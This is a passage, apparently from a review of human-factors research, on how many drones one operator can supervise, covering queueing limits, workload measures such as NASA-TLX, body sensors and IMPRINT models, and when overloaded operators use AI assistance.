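Errors rose over the course of a work period. Lee and colleagues calculated utilization from the start of the latest break, so it climbed from about 33% after the first task to 90% at the end. Their fitted straight line puts the error rate at 28% at the low end, 33% at 70% utilization and 36% at 90%, and they saw no threshold. But this task could not have produced the kind of threshold that Schmidt found, because a new aircraft needing a decision appeared only after the student had dealt with the last one, so there was no queue and no growing delay.

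Together, these studies support 70% as a planning limit on sustained work, mainly because waits become long and unstable above it. They don't show that people abruptly start to fail at that point. Saephan and Sadler doubt whether the range applies to crews who share several aircraft, and suggest that the best range may depend heavily on the application. A limit on the hourly average also doesn't address the burst of six, because the operator's average in that case was only 5%.

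The 40% limit has much less evidence behind it, as Saephan and Sadler cite only the 2007 cruise-missile experiment. Hart (2010) tested low workload at MIT in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*. Thirty people each supervised a mixed team of highly automated vehicles for four hours, searching for targets, tracking them and destroying hostile ones. They worked in groups of three in a mock control room, with snacks, magazines and internet access, and could win a $250 gift card for the best performance. The software prompted them to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group.

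The mission required people to be busy for only 1.9% of the time on average, but they were busy for 11.4%, whichever group they were in, because they created extra searches and asked for extra plans. Video recordings showed them attending only to the mission for 34% of the time, dividing their attention for 22% and ignoring the mission for 44%. Focused attention declined over the four hours.

Despite this, Hart found no clear drop in performance. Some participants did better than people in an earlier study with a moderate workload, and some did worse. Those who kept more of their attention on the screen did better, especially at tracking. Those who interacted more did better at searching and destroying but interfered with the automated tracking. Scores varied widely, perhaps partly because each mission had at most four targets to find and two hostile ones to destroy, so a single miss lowered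 a score considerably. Hart's figures also exclude time spent only watching the screen, so an operator with a utilization of 11% may have been attending to the mission for much longer. Limits from studies that count monitoring as work would therefore not apply to these figures.

The results give planners little reason to invent tasks to raise an operator's workload to 40%. The danger is that a burst of events could begin during the 44% of the time when people were not watching, and none of those events would be handled until the operator looked up. Hart's missions did not test what happens next, because their few events came far apart.

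### Whether tasks have to wait their turn

Queueing models of a single operator assume that a person does one thing at a time, but psychologists disagree about how true that is. *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) describes three accounts of why tasks interfere with each other.

In the scheduling account, usually called single-channel theory, some part of the mind or body can serve only one task at a time. The eyes, for example, can read only one small area of a screen at once. A 20-second task and a 10-second task then take 30 seconds together, plus the time needed to switch. In the single-resource account, people have one limited pool of attention that they can divide. Two easy tasks can overlap and perhaps take only 20 seconds, but two hard ones exceed the supply, and one or both suffer. In multiple-resource theory, there are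 several separate pools, for instance for seeing and hearing, or for spatial and verbal thinking. An operator following a truck on camera can therefore listen to a position report more easily than read it.

*Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) compared the accounts in an experiment with 36 student pilots, who flew one simulated drone and then two, or two and then one. The pilots flew to known targets and reported what they saw, looked for camouflaged targets on the way, and watched gauges for system failures. A third had only visual displays and steered by hand. Another third heard spoken instructions and an alarm for failures. The rest had an autopilot.

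| | Visual displays | Sound | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged targets found, one drone | 57% | 45% | 92% |
| Camouflaged targets found, two drones | 40% | 28% | 79% |
| Time to notice a failure, one drone | 7.2 s | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| Time to notice a failure, two drones | 10.9 s | 3.9 s | 11.2 s |

Pilots reported on the known targets almost as well with two drones as with one, so they apparently protected the main mission at the expense of the search. The autopilot helped pilots find targets partly because it flew straight, which kept the targets in view. But even among targets that appeared on camera, pilots with two drones found 52% without the autopilot and 79% with it.

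The scheduling account explains part of this. When both drones had a task at once, pilots with visual displays usually took longer to finish the two tasks than they would have taken doing one after the other. Wickens and colleagues attributed the extra time to switching back and forth. The strictest version of the account predicts that the response to the second task should take one second longer for each second sooner that the task arrives, but the data showed no such relationship.

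The single-resource account predicted how often pilots asked to see their instructions again and how many targets they found, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.93, but each correlation used only six data points, and the researchers had assigned the difficulty scores themselves. The same scores poorly predicted how pilots handled system failures, because they ignored the difference between seeing a warning and hearing one, which multiple-resource theory takes into account. With alarms, pilots noticed failures in about four seconds whether they had one drone or two. They could also deal with a failure on one drone while inspecting a target on the other, and this took less time than doing the two jobs separately. Wickens and colleagues had too few of these cases for a statistical test, and concluded that a valid model would need elements of all three accounts.

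People may also do one thing at a time by choice. In the 2002 experiment, in which 18 pilots each flew a single drone, alarms helped during routine flight but not while pilots were inspecting a target. Wickens and Dixon call this cognitive tunnelling, which means fixing on one task and neglecting the rest for too long. The 2003 experiment offered small cash prizes for good performance, and the tunnelling largely disappeared in the group with alarms. Wickens and colleagues took this as a sign that tunnelling is more a strategy than a built-in limit. But they were comparing two experiments with different pilots, and a $10 prize is a very different incentive from being under fire.

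When several visual tasks arrive together, adding up the task times therefore gives a sensible estimate of the total, though probably one that is slightly too low. A sound can alert operators to a problem while they are doing another task, but they still have to deal with the problem in turn. In every version, pilots took 9 to 12 seconds to diagnose and report a failure. The NASA pilots who had two traffic alerts at once seem to have had the same difficulty.

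### Models of operators under attack

Few models deal with several attackers at once. The US Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Center Pacific developed one by adapting an MIT simulation. In it, one operator defends an offshore oil platform with aircraft, surface vessels and underwater vehicles. The operator sends a surface vessel to an unknown contact, looks at the vessel's picture once it arrives, assigns an underwater vehicle if the contact is an enemy, and orders the attack when that vehicle is in place. Meanwhile, the operator has to steer all the vehicles away from hazards. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2014) describes the design but reports no results.

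The designers model this as a network of queues, in which a task passes from the operator to a vehicle and back again. This is closer to combat than a single line of customers, because each enemy contact returns to the operator several times. Six contacts would need 24 actions, which would take 12 minutes at 30 seconds each, instead of the three minutes in the simpler example. The vehicles' travel time would spread out this work, but several contacts can need the operator at once again when vessels arrive together.

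Andrews (2020), in *Human Performance Modeling*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, simulated a fighter pilot directing drones in air combat. The pilot's predicted workload peaked during heavy radio communications, and in the model, air-to-air engagements could delay or degrade those communications. Andrews still judged workload acceptable for a pilot with up to three drones against four enemies, provided that the pilot could use a mix of commands, from steering a drone on a heading to leaving more of the fight to its software. No pilot took part in the simulation, so that judgment depends on the times and difficulty ratings that Andrews gave each task. The model is better evidence of when workload peaks than of how many drones a pilot can supervise.

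*Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Naval Research Laboratory model built to predict overload as it develops. The model starts from the fan-out formulas but replaces their averages with the time pressure at each moment and where the operator is looking, estimated from eye fixations. When the model predicted that an operator was about to let a drone take damage in a hazard area, the system warned the operator. The warnings halved the rate of damage.

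The comparison group had no warnings, so the experiment can't show whether the eye-based forecast helps more than a simple alarm that sounds whenever a drone nears a hazard. The forecast may be worth having if it doesn't warn about dangers the operator has already seen, since a burst is a bad time for unnecessary alarms. But warnings mainly shorten the time before an operator notices trouble. When six drones need new routes at once, the operator still has to plan all six, and the last drone waits until the other five are done.

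## Measuring the operator's workload

Counting tasks and waits shows how much work reaches the operator, but not how much effort it takes. A unit can estimate effort by asking the operator, recording the operator's performance, recording signals from the body, or modelling the tasks in advance. Each method has weaknesses, so researchers usually combine several.

### Asking the operator

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which dates from the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Operators originally weighted the six scales, but *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that most researchers now skip this step because it takes time and has no clear benefit. These researchers use the plain average of the six ratings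 or, in some papers, the sum out of 600.

There is no agreed questionnaire score at which overload begins. *Continuous Assessment of Mental Workload During Complex Human–Machine Interaction* (Roques, Keriven Serpollet and colleagues, 2025) used 47.78 as the dividing line for helicopter pilots, the median of 152 published scores for piloting aircraft. Half of those scores are higher, so a crew that scores 55 isn't necessarily overloaded. The questionnaire is more useful for comparing the same people's workload with three drones and with four.

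Operators fill in a workload questionnaire after the run, so it doesn't distract them. But its single score for the whole run can't show whether the effort came from a three-minute burst or half an hour of steady work. Spoken ratings during the task show more about when workload changes. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) describes a simulator trial in which 30 people rated six kinds of load from 1 to 5, three times in each 15-minute session.

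Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, used spoken ratings in a military field exercise. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the swarm's commander to rate five kinds of load, plus stress and fatigue, from 1 to 7. To save time, the experimenter said only the commander's name and one word, such as "cognitive". If each answer takes three seconds, the seven ratings take about 20 seconds and would delay every waiting vehicle by that long during a burst of activity.

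Ratings also depend on the operator's honesty and self-knowledge. People want to look capable, and one strong impression can affect all their answers, as Diarra, Theurel and Paty (2025) note in *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*.

### Recording performance

Control stations can log performance continuously without interrupting the operator. The log can show how long each vehicle waited, which requests the operator never opened, and how many decisions were wrong. But operators can work harder to keep their results steady, so the figures may look normal until they have no capacity left.

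Easy tasks also leave little room for performance to differ. *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) compared two displays with 30 volunteers, who each supervised six simulated drones. Mission success was 88.4% with the ordinary display and 90.4% with one that highlighted urgent drones. With the highlighting, the volunteers' pupils and gaze changed in the direction that indicates lower workload.

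A secondary task measures spare capacity. The operator responds to a tone or a question while doing the main job, and slower responses suggest less spare capacity. The extra task adds to the workload, but designers can reduce this problem by using a minor task that is already part of the job, such as answering a superior's text questions in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

### Recording the body and the controls

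Body signals give a continuous record without requiring answers from the operator, though the operator has to wear or sit in front of the sensors. The main ones are these:

| Signal | How researchers record it | Usual change under higher workload | What else can change or spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Chest strap or electrodes, every beat | Faster rate, less variation between beats | Stress, exertion, heat |
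| Eyes | Cameras, for example 60 readings a second | Wider pupils, fewer blinks | Changes in light, head movement, headsets |
| Skin | Electrodes on the fingers, for example 128 readings a second | Higher electrical conductance | Sweating in heat, fatigue |
| Brain activity (EEG) | Electrodes on the scalp | Stronger theta waves at the front, weaker alpha waves further back | Muscle and head movement |
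| Blood oxygen in the brain (fNIRS) | Light sensors on the forehead | More oxygenated blood | Movement, outside light |
| Voice | Microphone | Louder, higher and faster speech | Background noise, silence |

These measures don't always change in the same direction. In the 35 workplace studies that Diarra and colleagues reviewed, surgeons under higher workload rested their gaze on fewer points, while construction workers rested theirs on more. Some studies found no change in heart rate, and only one of the 35 analysed speech. The review also cites evidence that heart rate varies by up to 50% in the field but by no more than 10% in the laboratory, so a warning threshold set in a simulator could produce many false alarms in the field.

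Fatigue also complicates workload measurement. *Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions* (Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues, 2026) found that student pilots' skin conductance and skin temperature rose steadily across flights, and the pilots reported more exhaustion after flying. A high reading late in a shift may therefore come from tiredness instead of the task.

EEG records brain activity directly, but most of the research on pilots took place in simulators, according to *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft*. One simulator model it cites identified workload correctly 82.6% of the time in pilots it had not been trained on. In *Monitoring pilots' mental workload in real flight conditions using multinomial logistic regression*, Haseeb, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) recorded EEG from 22 pilots in flight, using six dry electrodes and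 software to remove interference from the signal. Recording would be harder with a soldier who is running or wearing a helmet.

Control movements sometimes indicate workload better than body signals do. Roques and colleagues recorded nine professional pilots in a helicopter simulator but dropped two because of faulty sensors. They trained a model to distinguish high from low workload, as rated aloud by the pilots. The full model scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that used only the pilot's control movements or only the helicopter's state did about 10% better than one that used only body signals.

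That finding may not carry over to drones. A helicopter pilot moves the controls constantly, while a drone supervisor may sit still and study an image. Planke, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, had five people each supervise several simulated drones over a wildfire, and compared workload measures with an index of unfinished tasks. The average correlation with the index was 0.63 for brain activity, 0.65 for the scatter of the person's gaze, and only 0.21 for control inputs. With five participants these figures are rough, but they suggest that a log of unanswered requests is a better guide to a supervisor's workload than a count of clicks.

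### Predicting workload from a task model

The US Army's IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool) predicts workload without an operator. An analyst lists the tasks, gives each a start and end time, and scores its demands on seven components: vision, hearing, thinking, speech, touch, and fine and gross movement. On the speech scale, for example, simple speech scores 2 and a conversation scores 4. The software combines the scores of the tasks under way into a continuous forecast and treats a total of 60 or more as overload.

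The method adds no work for the operator and can be used before anyone builds the control station. But the forecast is fixed in advance and doesn't account for whether the operator is frightened, hot or new to the job. It also assumes that people act on schedule. When Fortune and colleagues compared IMPRINT's forecasts with recordings, they found that people answered radio calls late, spoke for varying lengths of time, missed some calls and sometimes thought out loud. Timing is even less certain in combat, so an analyst would need to simulate many versions of the same fight.

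### The Heard and Adams algorithm

Jamison Heard and Julie Adams combined sensors with a task model to estimate workload while a person works. Adams and colleagues took the system to the field exercise, where it worked as follows:

1. A chest strap recorded heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing rate and posture. A headset microphone recorded the voice, and a meter on the table recorded noise.
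2. For each measure, software took the last 30 seconds and calculated the average, the spread, and two figures for how fast the measure was rising or falling.
3. A separate neural network estimated each kind of load. Cognitive load came from heart rate, heart rate variability and noise, and physical load from heart rate, breathing and posture. Auditory load came from noise, and speech load from the loudness, pitch, rate and presence of speech.
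4. Visual load came from an IMPRINT model, because the commander's virtual-reality headset left no room for an eye tracker.
5. Every five seconds, the software added the five loads and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 100.
6. A total of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload.

Estimating each kind of load separately shows designers what sort of help the operator needs. It also limits the error when stress distorts one signal, because only some of the estimates use that signal.

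The estimate of visual load is a weak point for drone crews, because much of their work is visual. The software used the IMPRINT model's average visual load for the whole shift. Suppose the four measured loads add up to 34 and the average visual load is 5. The highest total in the IMPRINT model was 70.4, so the software would report 100 × (34 + 5) / 70.4, or about 55, which is normal. If the operator is watching two camera feeds and has an actual visual load of 10, the software would still report 55, but the correct figure is 62.5, which is overload.

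The estimates also respond more slowly than their five-second interval suggests. Each one covers 30 seconds, and the body takes time to react. Fortune and colleagues kept each workload level constant for five minutes in one trial because body signals need about that long to respond. The burst of six 30-second tasks in the previous section lasts only three minutes. This delay matters most if a control station uses the estimates to start assistance.

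Conditions in the exercise made workload harder to measure. The noise meter failed on every shift, and in the five shifts that produced any usable noise readings, only 22% of the readings were good. The researchers filled the gaps with random values around the average, so much of the auditory workload estimate, and part of the cognitive one, used these values instead of measurements. They lost speech data on several shifts because of a missing part and an experimenter's mistake. The sensors came from the laboratory, and the command room was often colder than the air outside.

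The algorithm's accuracy is also hard to judge because its developers trained and tested it against IMPRINT. Agreement between the two shows only that the sensors can reproduce the model's forecasts, not that they measure a person's effort.

### Newer estimates from speech and simulated users

Operators already wear microphones, which makes speech a convenient source of data. Fortune and colleagues estimated speech load on a scale from 0 to 4 from five-second windows of audio, updating the estimate every second. For speakers new to the software, the typical error was 1.78 points, or 330% of the average load that IMPRINT predicted, and the correlation with IMPRINT was only 0.08. When the researchers kept only the moments at which IMPRINT and a voice detector agreed on whether the person was speaking, the error fell to 0.46 points, or 25%, still above their target of less than 5%. Much of the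 larger error therefore comes from IMPRINT's timing, but the smaller figure understates the error because the filtering removed the difficult moments.

Speech load is only one part of workload. In *Predicting Cognitive Load from Speech and Interaction Dynamics in Dyadic Conversations*, Tahiya Chowdhury (2026) tried to predict NASA-TLX workload ratings from the voices of 53 pairs of people working together on video calls. The typical error was 5.1 points for time pressure and 4.8 for mental demand, nearly a quarter of the 0-to-21 scale. Measures of turn-taking, such as how often people interrupted each other, predicted time pressure better than the sound of their voices did.

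Chowdhury (2026), in *How Reliable Are Multimodal Signals of Conversational State?*, checked whether the measures stayed consistent when the same people did similar tasks twice. Voice measures scored 0.58, where 1 is perfect consistency, but fell to −0.11 after Chowdhury removed the differences between speakers, so they had mostly reflected who was talking. Measures based on word choice predicted time pressure well on familiar kinds of task but failed almost completely on casual conversation. A control station that estimates workload from operators' speech would need a baseline for each operator and a test on the actual mission. Delays in answering the radio may prove more useful than tone of voice, though none of these studies used military radio.

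Other researchers are trying to forecast workload ratings before anyone does the task. Kuo and colleagues had AI agents do office-type tasks while playing the part of a person, and then fill in the NASA-TLX. The agents' scores had a correlation of 0.83, in the best case, with those of 162 people who did the same tasks. But on the basic e-mail task, the agents' total averaged 57 out of 600, against 288 for people. In two of the three tasks, the agents also ranked the two harder versions in the opposite order from people. On a shopping website, for example, people rated hidden information as harder than extra steps, while the agents rated it as easier.

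Rescaling the agents' scores to match people's reduces the first error, but it requires ratings from people. It also doesn't fix the reversed order, a serious problem for anyone choosing between two displays. Agents could help a designer find an obviously clumsy menu before a trial, but these results give no basis for deciding how many drones a person can supervise. Experts also struggle to forecast workload. The model built by Roques and colleagues did worse when trained on instructors' advance estimates of pilots' workload than when trained on the pilots' own ratings.

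### When the measures disagree

An experiment with 101 college students shows that measures of workload can differ widely. Each student supervised four simulated drones for an hour, with six tasks a minute in the easier version and 14 in the harder one. The two main tasks, counting symbols in images and deciding whether to authorize a weapon release, came equally often in both versions. Software recommended an answer for each of these tasks and was right 80% of the time.

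| Measure | 6 tasks a minute | 14 tasks a minute |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX average | 46.2 | 57.1 |
| Correct decisions on the main tasks | 80.9% | 77.1% |
| Main-task items never opened | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| Distress score, before and after | 8.1, then 6.9 | 9.2, then 10.8 |

The two groups had a fairly large difference in average NASA-TLX scores, but their difference on the mental demand scale alone was small enough to be due to chance. Physical demand differed most, probably because the harder version needed so many mouse movements. Accuracy fell by only four points and distress rose slightly, while the number of unopened items more than doubled. Students in the two groups rated their own performance about the same.

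Students working at two levels of automation, one group with management by consent and the other with management by exception, reported similar workload and were about equally accurate. But the management-by-exception group left more items unopened, 7.1 against 5.1, and some of those items were weapon releases. Their software acted on unopened items by itself, so accuracy did not necessarily fall when a student had not looked at an item. A trial with only a questionnaire and an accuracy score would have missed this difference.

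In the field exercise, the commander's ratings conflicted with the sensor estimates during a demonstration for visitors. The commander rated stress at 6 out of 7 just before launching the robots. The algorithm then estimated overall workload at 54 and physical load at 61, although the commander was doing little physical work. The commander's own ratings came to 32. Across the 13 ratings on that shift, the correlation between the ratings and the estimates was about −0.6. Adams and colleagues attribute the high physical estimates to stress, and later to stress and fatigue, which affect heart rate and breathing. The ratings may also have been too low, since the commander was handling a great deal of work when they were lowest.

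When workload measures disagree, performance should decide whether a crew is overloaded, because overload means that performance suffers. This works only if the performance measure includes ignored requests and waiting times. If the operator's workload ratings rise while performance holds, the operator is probably using up spare capacity, and the unit should repeat the trial with a larger burst. If performance falls while ratings stay low, the operator may be bored or may not have noticed the problem, and gaze recordings can help to settle which. If only the body signals rise, the unit should first check for stress, heat and movement.

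### Choosing measures for a trial and an exercise

Suppose a unit wants to know whether one operator can supervise four drones instead of three. It plans a simulator trial and then a field exercise.

| | Simulator trial | Field exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Waiting times, unopened requests, errors, delay in answering radio questions | The same logs, plus an observer's timed notes |
| Ratings | NASA-TLX after every run, one spoken rating after each burst | Spoken ratings of workload and stress during lulls, NASA-TLX after the shift |
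| Body signals | Eye tracker, with a chest strap if available | Chest strap and the radio microphone |
| Task model | IMPRINT, to decide where to put the bursts | IMPRINT, for visual load only |

In the simulator, each operator should be tested with both three and four drones, with half starting on each number so that practice doesn't favour either. The light can be kept constant, so pupil size can be used to measure workload. The unit should set the pass mark beforehand. If a drone can safely wait 90 seconds, the four-drone test is passed when no drone waits longer than that in any burst and unopened requests don't increase. If the test is passed but NASA-TLX scores rise sharply and operators answer the radio more slowly, the unit should add another event to the burst before accepting the result.

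Researchers sometimes record much more than this. *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a trial that combined the NASA-TLX with blink rate, facial temperature and skin conductance. That suits a laboratory studying these signals, but a unit choosing between three drones and four can manage with fewer measures.

The field exercise needs fewer sensors and more preparation. EEG and skin conductance are poor choices for people who will sweat and move. Before the shift, operators can sit still for five minutes and then walk for five in full kit, to measure how much exertion and heat alone raise their heart rates. The experimenter should test every sensor on the operator and carry spares. Asking for two ratings instead of seven every ten minutes cuts the answers in a two-hour shift from 84 to 24, and the experimenter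 can skip a round during a burst. Operators can rate the burst afterwards while watching a replay, though by then they'll know how it ended.

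## When operators call on AI assistance themselves

During a burst of combat events, software that shortens tasks helps only if someone starts it. If that is the operator's job, she has to notice that she needs help, remember that the control station offers it, set it up, check its output and eventually take the task back. Each step takes attention when she has the least to spare.

People are poor judges of when they need help because they tend to be overconfident and inaccurate in estimating their own performance and workload, according to the research summary in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022). An operator focused on one drone's camera may not think to use the software. Setting up the software and checking its work also take time away from the other drones. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*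 (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an Air Force simulation in which people took longer to plan routes when the software did more of the planning, because they spent time verifying its imperfect suggestions. An operator who hands off tasks herself knows which ones the software has, but she still has to work out what it has done before she can take one back.

### What help costs during a burst

In the burst of six simultaneous events, each task takes 30 seconds without assistance, and the average wait is 75 seconds. If assistance takes 20 seconds to start and then cuts each task to 15 seconds, including the check, the first task waits 20 seconds instead of none, and the last waits 95 seconds instead of 150. The average wait falls to 57.5 seconds.

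If one output in five is wrong and takes 30 seconds to redo, the average task takes 21 seconds (15 + 30/5). The average waits, in seconds, are then:

| Simultaneous events | No assistance | Assistance that is always right | Assistance with one output in five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 41 |
| 4 | 45 | 42.5 | 51.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 62 |
| 6 | 75 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| 8 | 105 | 72.5 | 93.5 |

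Assistance that is always right shortens the average wait only when at least four events arrive together. When one output in five is wrong, it takes six events to shorten the wait, and the saving is then only 2.5 seconds.

The timing of the call matters as much as the size of the burst. The next table gives the average wait across the same six events, depending on when the operator starts the assistance:

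| When the operator starts it | Always right | One output in five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the burst | 37.5 s | 52.5 s |
| When the burst begins | 57.5 s | 72.5 s |
| After one task by hand | 66.7 s | 76.7 s |
| After two tasks by hand | 73.3 s | 79.3 s |
| After three tasks by hand | 77.5 s | 80.5 s |
| Never | 75 s | 75 s |

Starting the assistance during a lull still takes 20 seconds, but no drone is waiting for the operator. If she does three tasks by hand before asking for help, she has only three left, too few for the assistance to save more time than it takes to start. If one output in five is wrong, calling for help is worthwhile only before she has done any tasks by hand. Operators under pressure probably tend to try to cope first and ask for help when that fails.

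Average waiting times don't show how long the last drone waits. In an example with invented times, where a drone can safely wait 90 seconds, one operator can handle four simultaneous events by hand, five if she starts reliable AI assistance when the events begin, and seven if it is already running. If one in five of the AI's outputs is wrong, the last two figures fall to about four and five. A unit would have to measure its own times. Assistance that starts early can also go wrong if it plans from information that the first shots make obsolete.

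### When it makes sense to leave the software off

An operator who ignores the software may be making a good decision. Kirlik (1991), in *Acquisition and production of skilled behavior in dynamic decision-making tasks*, modelled laboratory experiments in which people supervised several activities and could use an autopilot whenever they liked. Many didn't use it as its designers had intended. According to the model, many of them may have been acting appropriately, because the designers had paid too little attention to the operator's other tasks.

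Kirlik's model predicts the best way to use an aid from the operator's other tasks and from the aid itself. For the tasks, it considers how often they come up, how long they take, and the penalty for delaying them. For the aid, it considers how long it takes to engage, how long it takes to disengage, and how well it performs compared with the person. Frequent short interruptions can make an autopilot not worth using, because the operator has to keep switching it on and off. *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction* argues that the work of programming, engaging and disengaging an aid can outweigh the benefit of the work it removes.

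In the burst example, taking a task back also takes time. If it takes ten seconds, the assistance saves the operator working time only when there are at least three events, instead of two. The aid's accuracy matters more. With six simultaneous events and 30 seconds to redo each error, the assistance no longer shortens the average wait once about 23% of its outputs are wrong. If more than half are wrong, the average task takes longer than doing it by hand, even if starting the assistance takes no time.

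Wickens and Dixon's 2005 review of experiments found that automation was worse than none when its reliability fell below about 70%, but this threshold depends on the situation. In the burst example, an aid that is right 70% of the time shortens the average wait only if at least eight events arrive together. An aid that only points to something the operator would have checked anyway could be worth having at lower reliability, because its errors do less harm.

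If a unit's logs show that operators rarely press the assistance button, Kirlik's argument suggests they may have learned that the assistance takes too long to start. A commander might otherwise conclude that they distrust the software or need more training. These explanations call for different remedies, and timing the steps in a simulator is an easy way to tell them apart.

Some settings take long enough that operators should use them only in quiet periods. Ruff and Calhoun describe a control mode that lets an operator draw a drone's future flight path as a bendable line on the map. Drawing a complex path typically took less than a minute, and they estimated that this would save about 90% of the attention needed to fly it by hand. This makes the mode well worth using for a long manoeuvre, but a minute of drawing at the start of a burst of activity would delay five other drones by a minute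 each.

### Whether overloaded operators ask for more help

If operators used assistance sensibly, they would start it more often as their task load rose, and early enough to benefit. Few experiments can test whether they do, because researchers usually switch the assistance on for everyone and record how people use it. The closest evidence from drone supervision is the MIT experiment with 12 operators and four simulated aircraft, which logged requests for a different kind of relief.

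Operators in that experiment could press a button to ask outside agencies to delay a scheduled strike. They could do so because an aircraft was running late or because they wanted to spread out a busy period. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell report the average number of requests in each 30-minute session. In sessions with 13 unexpected events, some of which came in groups of two or three within a minute, operators asked more often than in sessions with seven events:

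| Version of the scheduling display | Requests with 7 events | Requests with 13 events |
|---|---|---|
| Manual (table) | 1 | 5 |
| Passive (timeline) | 10 | 16 |
| Active (timeline, warnings and recommended changes) | 10 | 27 |
| Superactive (timeline and automatic firing) | 10 | 12 |

Overloaded operators called on AI assistance more often, but this didn't prevent poor performance. The group that asked most often, with 27 requests, had the lowest performance scores in the harder sessions. Each request added work, and the operators became worse at judging when to make one. The active display showed busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead. Those in the next five minutes were highly likely and later ones much less so, but operators under pressure treated them all as equally likely.

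The simulation always refused requests made when the deadline was imminent and almost always approved those made at least 15 minutes in advance. An operator who waits until she is sure she needs relief has therefore often waited too long to get it, as with starting software during a burst.

The experiment measured operators' requests to other people, not their calls on AI assistance. The active version also recommended schedule changes, so some of its 27 requests came from operators following its advice. With three operators per version, one person who used the button often could have shifted an average considerably. The differences between versions were not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

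Some overloaded operators dropped work instead. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time, missed three targets and let an aircraft stray slightly into a threat area. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent an aircraft through a threat area. Cummings and Mitchell take this as evidence that temporarily ignoring some vehicles works better. The comparison rests on a couple of operators, but it suggests that software could help by keeping the ignored aircraft safe. This would fit how people behave and require less setup than rearranging the whole schedule.

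Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues isolated the effect of having to ask for automation in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Students did three flight-related tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources and watching for failures in an automated system. Half could press a button that automated the tracking for ten seconds. Each of the others was paired with one of these students and received automation at the same moments, but had no control over it.

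The students with the button managed resources less well and reported higher workload. Because the pairing held the amount of automation constant, the difference probably came from having to decide and press. Students who pressed more often also tracked worse and reported more workload, but this is harder to interpret because struggling students may have pressed more. Each press gave only ten seconds of relief, which was little benefit for the effort of deciding. An operator who could start the software once for a whole busy period would have to make that decision less often.

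Operators may also decline help for reasons other than the time and effort of calling on it. Bailey and colleagues cite work from the early 1990s by Lee and Moray and by Riley, who argued that operators overwhelmingly prefer to keep manual control even when they could automate a task. But in simulated driving, Neubauer and colleagues found in 2012 that fatigued drivers were more likely to switch on the automation. Their task was monotonous, so they had time to do so.

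A more recent experiment shows how to record these choices properly. Seventeen active-duty military aviators did four simulated tasks at once and could automate any of them. The researchers separately recorded how long the automation was on, how often the aviators started it unprompted, and how often they started it after a prompt. Aviators performed significantly better when they kept the automation on for longer. If drone crews' control stations logged the same three measures along with the number of waiting tasks, a unit could see whether its operators turn on automation early, late or only when prompted.

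### Whether they depend more on help they already have

Operators' dependence on AI assistance is easier to study than their decisions to call on it. In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2020) had 101 students supervise four simulated drones at a lower or a higher task load, using software whose recommendations were right 80% of the time. The busier students depended on the software less, although accepting its recommendations would have saved effort and the researchers had predicted more dependence. Conscientious students were especially likely to overrule the software under high demand, apparently because they wanted to take charge themselves.

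The students in the busier group made the right decision 77.1% of the time and would have done about three percentage points better by accepting every recommendation. The less busy group was right 80.9% of the time, about one point better than the software alone. On these tasks, human checking improved accuracy only when people had time for it. These averages count a wrong strike the same as a miscounted symbol, so they don't show that operators should approve every weapon release the software recommends.

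Another experiment used the same simulator at a low task load. For two hours, 131 students each supervised four drones, with about two tasks a minute. The software was right 86.7% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. The harder task was telling friendly tanks from enemy ones before authorizing a strike. Accuracy on that task fell over time, especially with the less reliable software. The researchers tested whether tired people would rely on the software more to save effort, but on the tank task, students relied on it less as the session went on.

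However, agreement is an imperfect measure of dependence. The two-hour experiment measured how often students confirmed the software's recommendations. A student who made no mistakes would confirm 86.7% of the better software's recommendations, because that many were right. A tired student who misjudges the tanks will disagree with the software more often without trusting it any less. The drop in measured dependence may therefore partly reflect more human mistakes, and the same could be true of the overloaded students. Lin and colleagues' results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that overload makes people approve everything, because that would have raised agreement.

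The software was always running, so these students never chose when to start it, and the study didn't test whether an overloaded operator would remember to call on it. The results do show that busy people don't always make good use of a reasonably accurate recommendation.

### Target cues that are often wrong

Some assistance only directs the operator's attention. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, tested this kind with 24 students who did the work of a gunner in an armoured vehicle while operating a ground robot and answering questions over a voice link. Marks on the screen and vibrations around the waist pointed to possible enemies. The experimenters assigned this assistance, and the students could only choose whether to follow the cues.

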